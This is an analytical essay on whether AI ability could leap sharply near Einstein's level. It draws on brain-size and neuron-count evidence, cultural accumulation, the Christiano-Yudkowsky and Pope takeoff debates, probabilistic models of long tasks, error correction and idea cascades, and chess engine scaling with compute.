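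Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares compare human and chimpanzee brains in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, with a more developed prefrontal cortex and some differences in wiring, but it has the same main parts. Nobody has found an extra engineering module that would explain why only humans have been to the Moon. The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, and Yudkowsky and Soares infer that this growth carried them across at least one threshold.

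The human threshold has been compared to a pile of uranium, where adding a little more material can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing. But a chain reaction is a feedback loop. If humans crossed their threshold through a similar loop, with knowledge helping people gain more knowledge, that is poor evidence that AI ability could jump without one.

Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know what the threshold was, so they cannot tell how close any AI is to a similar point. It may have been communication, or a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication worthwhile. Several abilities may each have had to become good enough before the combination worked, or the cause may be something nobody has considered. Specialists do not know much more. Laland and Seed (2021), in *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, call the subject "poorly understood".

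### Counting neurons

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has counted the cells in the extra brain tissue. As she explained in a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, her laboratory dissolves brain tissue into a soup of known volume, stains the cell nuclei and counts them in samples under a microscope. Each cell has one nucleus, so the count gives the number of cells.

Herculano-Houzel's results, reviewed in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), show that brain size scales with the number of neurons differently in different groups of mammals. A rodent brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times the neurons is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent brain the size of a human's would have about 12 billion neurons, whereas a human brain has 86 billion, as the primate rule predicts. *The Human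 Brain in Numbers* (2009) therefore calls the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain". The same rule predicts 28 billion neurons for a chimpanzee, about a third as many as a person has.

Elephants are an apparent exception to the pattern because they have 257 billion neurons, but only 5.6 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, about a third of the human number. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement and may be so large because of the trunk.

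Great apes have about half as many cortical neurons as people. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution* puts the difference at roughly 8 billion cells, or almost 3 million extra neurons an hour over the 112 days in which a human fetus produces them. The likely causes are a larger stock of parent cells and a longer period of production, while the layers of the cortex stayed the same. This is good evidence that a small design change can greatly enlarge a brain, since one more round of division would double the number of parent cells. It doesn't show how much the extra neurons increased ability.

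Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that people can store more information than other animals and pass it between mental systems faster, and that this difference in quantity produces differences in kind. To see that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse, an animal must hold four items in mind at once, so one that can hold only three will fail however long it tries. In one study they describe, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- and two-stage solutions to a puzzle box by watching others, but only three- and four-year-old children learned the three-stage solution.

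That is a threshold effect without a feedback loop, so it is closer to what the 2024 argument needs. But different tasks require different capacities, so TsviBT's point that abilities arrive at many different levels applies here too. A jump near Einstein's level would require many important problems to have nearly the same threshold. Cantlon and Piantadosi also limit their argument to differences between species, and warn that other factors may explain differences within a species.

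### What culture added

Herculano-Houzel's figures for extinct species are a problem for any account based on brains alone. She and a colleague used skull sizes to estimate that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion neurons and that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion, which is within the modern human range. Yet Neanderthals built no cities, and our own species built none for most of the past 300,000 years.

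The anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributes the delay to the slow accumulation of culture. Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) summarises his view that human brilliance comes more from sharing information in communities and across generations than from the innate intelligence of individuals. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders starved in 1861 in a part of the Australian interior where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a plant the Yandruwandha also ate, but did not know how to prepare it safely.

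A crude calculation shows how much the comparison between humans and chimpanzees depends on its date. Suppose we measure a species' accomplishment by its population, and that there were about a million chimpanzees before people destroyed much of their habitat. Humans have three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, and when farming began there were perhaps 5 million people, or five times the chimpanzee population. That gives an elasticity of about 1.5. Today's population of 8 billion gives an elasticity of about 8, but human brains are much the same as they were then, so most of the apparent steepness appeared after the brain had stopped growing.

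Learning from culture still requires a brain that can absorb it. Kanzi, a bonobo whom researchers trained to use symbols, understood many sentences, but his own utterances were shorter on average than a two-year-old child's. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that other primates fall short of human children even when people give them more social teaching. The larger brain was probably necessary for the jump in human ability, and accumulated knowledge then accounted for most of that jump.

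### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, argued in a 2018 essay that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution never selected them for technological ability. In his view, the quality a process optimises for changes smoothly, but other qualities can change abruptly as side effects. AI developers optimise for usefulness, so it should rise smoothly.

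He also set a limit on how much we can learn from the chimpanzee case. Let p be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that evolution's indifference to technology would by itself produce a sudden jump. The chance of a jump was then at least p even if intelligence has no tendency to jump, so seeing one can multiply the odds of such a tendency by at most 1/p. If p is one half, the odds can at most double.

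In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that explanations that excuse the few awkward facts often deserve a low probability. He also argued that the human case is evidence about which designs are possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals could also build nuclear plants. Because natural selection adds a few genes at a time, he reasoned, a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a huge range of subjects. He estimated that chimpanzees had at least 95 per cent of humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10 per cent of their impact.

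This shows that such a change exists but not that AI developers will come upon it suddenly. Yudkowsky accepted that the curve should look somewhat different when people aim for generality. Christiano argued in his essay that developers would sacrifice other qualities, such as speed, to get generality early, so the first general systems would be weak. Yudkowsky found this "very plausibly true", but saw no reason why such a system should improve slowly once its owners gave it 100 times the computing power.

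*Continuing the takeoffs debate* ties part of the dispute to whether some simple change would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, a biological question that nobody has run an experiment to answer. If such a change exists, evolution could have made it much earlier had it been selecting for culture, and the human jump would then have been more gradual.

### Predictions for AI that starts with human culture

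Language models are trained on a large part of humanity's written knowledge. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language and science may therefore not act as thresholds for AI as they did for people. They expect that some other missing piece, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, might make everything "click". Their prediction specifies no date or level of ability, so a long run of smooth progress would be little evidence against it.

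The neuron counts suggest that AI should keep improving as it grows, without any special component, but not that tripling its size has an unusual effect. By Yudkowsky and Soares's figures, the largest models grew from 1.5 billion adjustable parameters in GPT-2 to an unofficially estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is between six and seven triplings in four years, each proportionally about as large as the increase from chimpanzee to human. The models became far more useful, but no single tripling produced a difference like the one between apes and people.

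If Henrich is right, AI systems started with the knowledge that people took thousands of generations to collect. Most of the human jump is then already in the training data, and further gains depend on how fast AI systems add to that knowledge and share it. Many copies that pooled their discoveries could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, but the jump would then come from the group rather than from one slightly cleverer mind. Christiano's argument implies smooth progress on whatever developers measure and reward, but allows for surprises elsewhere.

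The AI researcher Quintin Pope gives the most detailed case against applying the human example to AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) addresses the fear that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the process that trains it. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. At a conservative two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture saves even one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Pope argues that the human jump came when people found a way to pass on more of what they learned.

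AI development has no comparable waste. Developers put most of their computing power into a single large model and use much smaller ones to help choose its settings. They do not train millions of small models and delete them all after making one adjustment to the design. OpenAI could predict some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope therefore sees no untapped billionfold gain for AI, and holds that scaling up an individual brain always had continuous effects.

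Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible if AI systems contribute to AI research or seek out new training data that gives them useful abilities. Both are forms of self-improvement, because something the system produces goes into later training. If Pope is right, the human example is not evidence that AI ability could jump without self-improvement.

One critic of Pope's account of evolution replied that animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, including imitation. In two regions of the monkey brain, about 10 per cent of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If animals could learn from each other for so long, a limit on how much they could pass on may not have been what held them back. Culture may have begun when people stumbled on a first idea or practice worth copying. That would make its start more like a lucky discovery,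 and a similar event in AI harder to rule out. The same critic noted that GPT-4 did not retain what a user taught it from one conversation to the next. A second critic, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that Pope's standard would rule out almost every historical analogy, since the mechanism behind a past event rarely carries over exactly.

Pope's arithmetic shows convincingly that culture could have produced the human jump without any sudden change in individual brains. It leaves open whether AI still has comparable sources of improvement to draw on. A system that kept what all its copies learned at work would have an advantage over models that are trained once and then frozen, but nobody yet knows how large that advantage would be.

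### Size and genes among people

Einstein and an ordinary physics professor belonged to the same species and learned from the same culture, so the chimpanzee comparison cannot explain the difference between them. Brain size also explains little of it. Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams at autopsy, which is unremarkable for a man of 76.

People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.24 from more than 8,000 people, which rises to 0.39 in healthy adults who took the better tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* notes that researchers more often reported strong positive results than weak ones, so some early estimates were probably too high. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and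 colleagues, 2019) has the largest single sample, with brain scans and at least one test for 18,426 people aged 44 to 81, and found a correlation of 0.276.

Squaring the correlation of 0.276 shows that about 8 per cent of the variation in scores is associated with brain size. A standard deviation of brain volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so someone with a brain 10 per cent larger than average would score about 4 IQ points higher. At the same rate, someone with a brain a third of the normal size would score only 27 points lower, which is far less than the difference between a person and a chimpanzee. Either size matters much more in smaller brains, or human and chimpanzee brains differ in more than size.

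People with similar amounts of brain tissue differ widely in ability. This supports the 2024 post's claim that ability depends heavily on factors other than brain size. The post calls these factors hyperparameters, which suggests a few settings with large effects, but the genetic evidence points to a very large number with small effects.

A gene variant's effect is additive if it is the same whatever other variants the person carries. If all genetic effects were additive, fraternal twins, who share half their variable genes, would be at least half as similar as identical twins. Thomas Bouchard and Matt McGue pooled 111 family studies in 1981 and found that IQ scores correlated at 0.86 in identical twins and 0.60 in fraternal twins. Partly because twins also share a home, the second figure is more than half the first, so special combinations of genes are unlikely to have large effects on IQ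 scores.

In a simplified additive model, ability depends on 10,000 places in the genome, everyone has two copies of each, and each copy has an even chance of being the better version. An average person then has 10,000 better copies out of 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 71. The post's great professor, at +5.4 standard deviations, has 10,382 better copies, and its Einstein, at +6.4, has 10,453. They differ at about one copy in 280. This is a small difference in inputs, but gaining 71 better copies would raise an average person's ability by the same amount. The model has no threshold, and an engineer who found one of the better settings would gain one seventy-first of a standard deviation.

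The psychologist David Lykken thought that genius might work differently. In 1982 he coined the word "emergenesis" for traits that depend on a whole configuration of genes, so that changing one gene can eliminate the trait. Identical twins share the configuration, but other relatives usually do not. If a trait requires ten rare variants on different chromosomes and a parent has one copy of each, the chance that a child inherits all ten from that parent is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. Lykken's idea could explain why a prodigy may appear in an undistinguished family and have no children of equal ability. One of his examples was the racehorse Secretariat, who sired hundreds of foals but none as fast as himself.

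The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar idea about species, that every human mental trait may exist in some other animal and only the combination may be unique to humans.

Emergenesis would support the 2024 argument much better than additive genes do, because a system with nine of ten necessary features might be unremarkable, and adding the tenth would transform it. But the evidence that genius is emergenic consists mainly of striking biographies. The evidence for additive effects is far stronger for ordinary differences in test scores, though we can infer little from it, too, about people as rare as Einstein. Variation can also look additive across a population even when genes interact within each person, especially if most of the variants are rare.

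### Unused capacity

One reader's objection to the 2024 post resembles Christiano's point about chimpanzees, but it concerns differences among humans. The reader argued that evolution never tuned people for abstract physics, whereas developers already tune AI models for such work and should have little unused capacity left to release. The reader compared ordinary people to a powerful language model fine-tuned only for finding food and raising children. The reader also cited savants, who have an extraordinary skill in one narrow field and often serious difficulties in others, as a sign that slight differences between brains can release abilities that most people never use.

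The post's footnote about inherited restraints describes a different mechanism, in which evolution actively held back a basic design at least as capable as Einstein's brain. The author calls this plausible but far from certain, and replies that Einstein still far outdid rivals with few restraints. The strength of that reply depends on how the restraints work. If there are many, each with a small effect, the runners-up had only a few more than Einstein, and his large lead is indeed surprising. If there are a few strong ones, he may have lacked one that all his rivals had.

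Savants fit the idea of untuned capacity, but John von Neumann fits it less well. He made major contributions to mathematics, physics, economics and computing, and reportedly corrected an expert on Byzantine history over a date. A chance adjustment for abstract physics would not explain such breadth. It looks more like the result of an increase in general ability, which natural selection was more likely to favour, although a larger or busier brain uses more energy. Herculano-Houzel estimates that a human brain uses about 516 kilocalories a day, a quarter of the body's total.

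The claim about AI was too confident when the reader made it in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training an existing model by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, with no change in the size or design of the network. The model had a large unused capacity for mathematics, although developers were already routinely trying to improve models' mathematical ability. Companies have since put much more effort into this kind of training, so it should produce smaller gains now, but a better tuning method could reveal more unused capacity.

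Such a release needs no self-improvement, and it could happen well below Einstein's level or well above it. The level depends on how poorly earlier training used the system, so there is no reason to expect a jump near genius in particular. The objection is least reassuring about new designs. If developers one day build AI that learns as brains do, as the researcher Steven Byrnes expects, they could tune it for abstract thought from the start. If the brain's basic design really is as capable as Einstein's, their first well-tuned version might skip most of the human range.

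## Mathematical models of small gains with large effects

The evidence from careers and brains shows that people with similar minds can accomplish very different amounts, but it does not explain why. In several simple models, a smooth gain in ability can produce a steep gain in accomplishment without any self-improvement. The 2024 argument also depends on where on the scale of ability each model becomes steep.

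### Long chains of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a system gets each one right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If mistakes are independent,

chance of success = pⁿ.

A system with p = 0.99 completes a 500-step task about 0.7 per cent of the time. Raising p to 0.999 lifts that to 61 per cent. Setting pⁿ equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for n gives the longest task the system can do at that rate:

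n = ln(s) / ln(p).

For s = 0.5, the length rises from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made of short questions can hide progress. On such a test, a rise from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes it look as if progress has nearly stopped.

The formula has no threshold at high accuracy. When the error rate e = 1 − p is small, the length is close to 0.69/e, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, however small the error rate already is. The sharp growth beyond 80 per cent accuracy that Sinha and colleagues highlight comes from plotting length against accuracy. The curve is almost a straight line when length is plotted against the error rate on logarithmic axes.

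For a task of fixed length, success rises steeply over a range of error rates that is narrow in percentage points but wide in proportion. The success rate on a 500-step task rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the error rate per step falls from 0.46 to 0.02 per cent, a 22-fold improvement. A 50-step task makes the same transition at error rates ten times higher, and a 5,000-step task at rates ten times lower. A jump near genius level would again require many valuable problems to have similar thresholds, which here means similar numbers of steps. The formula also doesn't include the resources needed to reduce errors. A small drop in percentage points could still require a large increase in compute, such as a hundredfold increase to cut errors tenfold.

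Sinha and colleagues tested how models handle long chains of steps by giving them a list of common words, each paired with a number, then naming words each turn and asking for a running total of their numbers. This takes no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its total was wrong in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy fell partly because its own mistakes led to more mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, and larger models were no less vulnerable. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem.

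The researchers also measured how many steps such models could complete in one turn with at least 80 per cent success. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, completed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 was 99.99 per cent accurate per step and Claude 4 Sonnet 99.95 per cent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points let GPT-5 complete five times as many steps.

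### Are the mistakes independent?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long software and research tasks take people. It then reports each AI agent's time horizon, the length of task the agent completes half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need. The time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that must succeed 80 per cent of the time can handle tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and one that must succeed 99 per cent of the time can handle tasks about a seventieth as long.

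The fit was only rough. METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that the task lengths at which AI models succeeded 80 per cent of the time were four to six times shorter than those at which they succeeded 50 per cent of the time. A half-life predicts that they would be three times shorter. People's results departed much further from the pattern. They completed 90-minute tasks about half the time, so at a constant failure rate they should have completed 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20 per cent.

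In February 2026, Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had convinced him that an agent that survives the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in each further minute. If so, agents would do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones. He also warned that two curves fit the data about equally well, but their estimates of the length of task an agent can do with 99 per cent reliability differ by a factor of 20.

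In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that METR's success curves cannot show whether an agent's failure rate falls during a task. Suppose each task has a constant failure rate per minute, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. Agents soon fail the harder tasks, so the tasks still in progress are mostly easy, and the average failure rate appears to fall even though the rate for each task stays the same.

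Zhao then tested directly whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. A small open model did a chain of multiplications and additions. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had only 24 steps, but in only 573 when the task had 48. A second model showed a larger drop. In a follow-up on the first model, most of the loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The error rate was also higher in the second half of the 48-step task, but it returned to that of a short task when Zhao gave the model that half as a separate task with the correct starting value.

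So the steps are not independent, at least on this kind of task, and pⁿ is too optimistic when p is measured on short tasks. The exponential shape holds up better. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs and finds that pⁿ describes the decline best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, strong models stay nearly perfect up to some critical length and then collapse. A small improvement that raised this critical length would bring a range of longer tasks within reach at once, which is the closest thing to a jump in these data. But the collapses occur at particular task lengths, and nothing links them to a particular level of ability.

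Chains of steps are also a poor model of what Einstein did. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, points out that METR's longer tasks are also harder, so time horizons measure a mix of consistency and the ability to see a difficult solution at all. If p is zero at one step, the whole chain fails, however reliable the other steps are. Proposing light quanta took one step that almost no other physicist was willing to take, and making fewer algebra mistakes would not have helped the others take it.

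### Catching mistakes

A system that makes mistakes may still finish a long task if it catches them in time. If it makes mistakes at a rate of e per step and catches a fraction f of them before they do harm, the task length it completes half the time is 0.69/(e(1 − f)) steps. With one mistake per hundred steps, catching 90 per cent of them extends that length from 69 steps to about 690, and catching 99 per cent extends it to about 6,900. The length grows without limit as f approaches 1, but according to the LessWrong post, any rate of unrecoverable error above zero keeps it finite.

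A true threshold appears when the checking can be stacked in layers. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a circuit built from unreliable parts could compute reliably. His method was to run three copies and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability e and the vote itself is reliable, the result is wrong with probability

3e² − 2e³.

An error rate of 10 per cent falls to 2.8 per cent after one round, 0.23 per cent after two and 0.002 per cent after three. If the rate starts above 50 per cent, every round raises it.

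The parts that take the vote can fail too. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) reports that von Neumann's construction still works if every part fails independently up to 0.73 per cent of the time. For circuits made of two-input parts, in which each output feeds only one other part, *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) establishes an exact limit of about 8.9 per cent. Adding parts can make any such computation reliable if the failure rate is below this limit, but not if it is at the limit. This sharp threshold effect fits the 2024 argument well and involves no self-improvement.

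Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did something similar with language models. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call of a small, cheap OpenAI model and sampled answers until one led by three votes. If the right answer comes up with probability p and a single rival takes the rest, a winning margin of v votes selects the right one with probability

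1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v).

A model that gets each step right with probability p = 0.99 would complete the whole puzzle about a third of the time with a margin of three, and 99 per cent of the time with a margin of four. The real model was more accurate than this on each step, and it finished the run without a mistake. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works only if p is above one half and the samples do not all make the same mistake. It also has to happen at every step, since Sinha and colleagues found that voting on whole answers barely helped. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. On a step where only one sample in ten contains the right insight, voting would reliably discard it.

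The threshold for routine work is therefore far below genius level, and a cheap model passed it in 2025. Von Neumann expected his result because animal brains already compute reliably with noisy parts.

Few real tasks come with a fixed strategy, so a system usually has to judge its own work. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the share c of wrong answers that a review fixes from the share g of right answers that it spoils. If a fraction p of the answers was right to begin with,

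change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pg.

If a system has accuracy p, reviewing its own answers helps only if c, the chance of correcting a wrong answer, is more than p/(1 − p) times g, the chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one. That multiple is 3 at 75 per cent accuracy and 19 at 95 per cent, so self-review is less likely to help as a system improves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) also hypothesizes that stronger models make deeper mistakes, which are harder to correct.

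If each review corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability g, repeated reviews settle at an accuracy of c/(c + g). With c = 0.3 and g = 0.02, the ceiling is 94 per cent. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a curve of this kind in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), with each round closing a fixed share of the remaining gap to the ceiling. In the experiments reported in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), almost all the gain came from the first revision.

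A trustworthy outside check can reduce g to zero, which removes the ceiling. In an earlier experiment that Reitich reanalyses, GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems, but its score fell to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. When the researchers let it revise only the wrong answers, its score rose to 195. An error-correction jump may therefore depend more on whether a system's field has easy, reliable checks, such as a program's tests or software that verifies proofs, than on how clever the system is.

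An appendix to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* argues that if an AI could do everything human experts can at some fixed success rate, its time horizon would be infinite, because there would be no longest task it could do. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to become faster than exponential at some point. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential?*, another LessWrong post, objects that this assumes such an AI will arrive, when the same premise could equally show that it is out of reach on the current trend. The post favors a different argument, in which an AI able to do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it. That would be a jump without self-improvement, but at the level of a competent employee.

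### Ideas that lead to other ideas

A discovery can also make further discoveries possible. Suppose each new idea leads on average to k more. As in a self-improvement loop, the successive gains add up to

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is below 1.

The total is 10 at k = 0.9 and 100 at k = 0.99. At k = 1 or above, the run may continue forever, but it can still end. If the number of follow-up ideas varies randomly around an average of 1.1, about 82 per cent of runs that start from a single idea still die out.

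This is a capability cascade. Its loop runs through knowledge, so it involves no self-improvement unless some of the ideas go into building AI.

Ability affects the total number of ideas through k, and a small gain in ability has a larger effect in this model than in any other here. Suppose each idea suggests ten possible follow-ups and a thinker succeeds with 9 per cent of them, so k = 0.9. A thinker who succeeds with 9.9 per cent is a tenth better but gets ten times as many ideas from each starting point. At 10 per cent, k reaches 1 and the total has no limit.

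The standard physical example is the first artificial nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. It was a pile of about 45,000 graphite blocks with uranium inside. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The team added layers to the pile until k, the average number of neutrons each neutron led to in the next generation, exceeded one. That day k reached about 1.0006. If k had been 0.9994, each neutron from outside would have produced about 1,700 in total and the reaction would have faded. At 1.0006, the reaction rate doubled about every two minutes until Fermi shut the reactor down at half a watt.

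The pile was less alarming than its reputation in two ways. Its reaction grew slowly just above the threshold, because doubling took more than a thousand generations and a small share of the neutrons emerged seconds late. Fermi's team also used neutron counts from each new layer to predict when the pile would sustain itself, which was possible because the amplification, 1/(1 − k), climbs steeply before k reaches 1. If discoveries behave like this, a field near its threshold should produce longer and longer runs of related results before crossing it.

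But ideas differ from neutrons in ways that could change k during a run. In the pile, k stayed constant because neutrons are interchangeable and the reaction used up a negligible part of the uranium. Thinkers tend to take the easiest follow-ups first, and two lines of work often arrive at the same result, so k should fall as a run proceeds. However, an idea remains available after it is used, unlike a neutron, and can combine with every other idea. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so k might rise for a while in a young field. Nobody has measured k for any field of science, or how it varies with ability.

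The threshold in the model is also not set at genius level. If each idea in a field leads to 20 possible follow-ups, research becomes self-sustaining at a 5 per cent success rate. With five follow-ups per idea, it needs 20 per cent. Science as a whole has kept itself going for centuries with mostly ordinary scientists, because one person's idea triggers another's. A single system that could keep a run of ideas going alone might be new. That could plausibly require something like Einstein's ability, but nothing in the model implies that it would.

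### Whether general reasoning is all-or-nothing

Some people who write about AI risk think that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. In their view, a system without it needs outside signals, such as trial and error, to refine its rules of thumb for each new subject, while a system with it can invent abstract concepts, reason about them, and build further concepts on them. Once a system can do this, it can come to understand an unfamiliar science by thought alone, and its progress should suddenly accelerate.

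Computer science has a precedent for such a property. A machine whose only memory is one counter, which it can raise, lower and compare with zero, is limited in what it can compute. Marvin Minsky proved in the 1960s that adding a second counter makes the machine universal, meaning that it can compute anything an ordinary computer can. However, the two-counter machine has to encode all its data as enormous numbers and count through them one at a time, so it is too slow for the second counter to make much practical difference.

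Critics make the same reply about minds. They can accept that universality is binary and still expect smooth progress, because the properties it depends on, such as the complexity and generality of a system's learned rules, improve gradually. A system that has only just become able to chain new concepts will do it badly. Current language models may already have crossed the threshold without anyone noticing a jump. A system that could build on its own concepts would create a new feedback loop, but critics see no reason to expect it to be much stronger than existing loops, such as AI helping with AI research.

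Those who expect a jump answer that existing data may already contain enough information to settle many open scientific questions. AI predicts the shapes of proteins better than any method people worked out by hand, so a better method was available. A mind that could extract such answers by reasoning would outpace one that had to wait for experiments. But protein folding only partly supports this argument, because the program that solved it was a specialist trained on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Its success shows that data can contain more information than people have noticed, but not that extracting it requires universality.

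The debate is largely irrelevant to the claim about Einstein. If there is a universality threshold, a line between minds that can master any subject in principle and minds that cannot, it might separate people from chimpanzees. But ordinary adults are presumably above it, so it could not separate Einstein from a physics professor.

### What would stop a run of discoveries

Even a run with k above 1 draws on a limited stock of related results. Suppose a field contains N of them and each discovery points to k at random, some of which people have already found. If the run ends after a share z of the field, any given result has escaped discovery with probability of about e^(−kz), so

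z = 1 − e^(−kz).

In a field of 1,000 results with k = 1.1, a run that survives its early stages ends after about 176 results. At k = 0.9 it would end after about 10, and at k = 2 it would cover 80 per cent of the field. Passing k = 1 still matters a great deal, but it no longer leads to an explosion.

Problems may also get harder faster than the solver improves. If each new result takes a chain of reasoning twice as long as the last, a tenfold cut in the error rate would make chains ten times as long feasible but add only three or four results.

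Experiments take time however fast a system thinks. If they account for a tenth of the time a project needs, even an infinitely fast thinker could finish it only ten times faster. Astronomers did not measure the bending of starlight that general relativity predicts until the eclipse of May 1919, more than three years after Einstein finished the theory. *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, an essay on the long-term effects of AI, grants that such bottlenecks will slow change "for a while" but expects advanced AI to find ways around them. Its example is a robot economy on the asteroid Ceres that doubles in size every year from 2055, so even in that example getting around the bottlenecks takes decades. Mathematics has no experiments to wait for, so a run of discoveries there would slow only as the problems became harder or the related results ran out.

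## How ability rises with computing power in chess and Go

The models describe possible causes of a steep curve, but measurements are needed to tell whether a real curve steepens near the top of the human range. Board games are the best place to measure this because programs have played chess and Go at every level from beginner to far above the world champion, and researchers know roughly how much computing power many of them used.

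### The Elo scale

Chess players measure strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo designed. If one player's rating is d points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A chess player with a lead of 100 Elo points over an opponent has an expected score of 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points raises this to 76 per cent, and a lead of 400 raises it to 91 per cent. An average club player has about 1,500 points and a player of national standard has over 2,000, according to *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012). Magnus Carlsen set the human record of 2,882 in 2014.

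The rating scale is logarithmic. If we define a player's strength as 10^(rating/400) and ignore draws, the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two players' strengths. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that when ratings rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength follows a power law in compute. The exponent, an elasticity like m in the earlier arithmetic, is the number of rating points gained from ten times the compute, divided by 400. If there were a threshold near the level of the best human players, the line of ratings against the logarithm of compute would bend upwards there.

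### What a doubling of compute buys

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected results for chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. Ten times the compute was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 per doubling. A program with twice its opponent's compute would score about 60 per cent. The elasticity of playing strength with respect to compute is about 0.6. A straight line relating Elo to the logarithm of compute accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in chess and 49 per cent in Go. But later programs had better software as well as faster machines, so these figures combine the effects of both.

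Running one program at different speeds separates them. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* tests the chess engine Stockfish 8 this way. The experimenter repeatedly halved the number of positions it could examine per move and played each version against the next. Its rating fell from 3,302 at 17.5 million positions to 1,903 at about 4,300. At the top, a doubling added only 14 points. Between master and champion level, it added between 86 and 277, a wide range because the measurements were noisy. The discussion below the post gives a smoother curve for another engine, Houdini 3. If its full-speed rating was near 3,200, as the experimenter guessed, a doubling added 303 points at a rating of 1,280, 179 at 2,308, 134 around Carlsen's record and 79 at 3,121. Each doubling added less as the rating rose, with no unusual change at the champion's level.

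Draws explain part of the shrinkage. Extra time still improves an engine's moves, but a careful opponent can often draw anyway. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's own test results, includes a match between two copies of an older version, one with eight times as much time as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and drew 434, a lead of 218 points, or 73 per doubling. For the more recent Stockfish 14, the page's figures imply about 21 points per doubling from ordinary openings, but 39 from openings that favour one side and so produce fewer draws.

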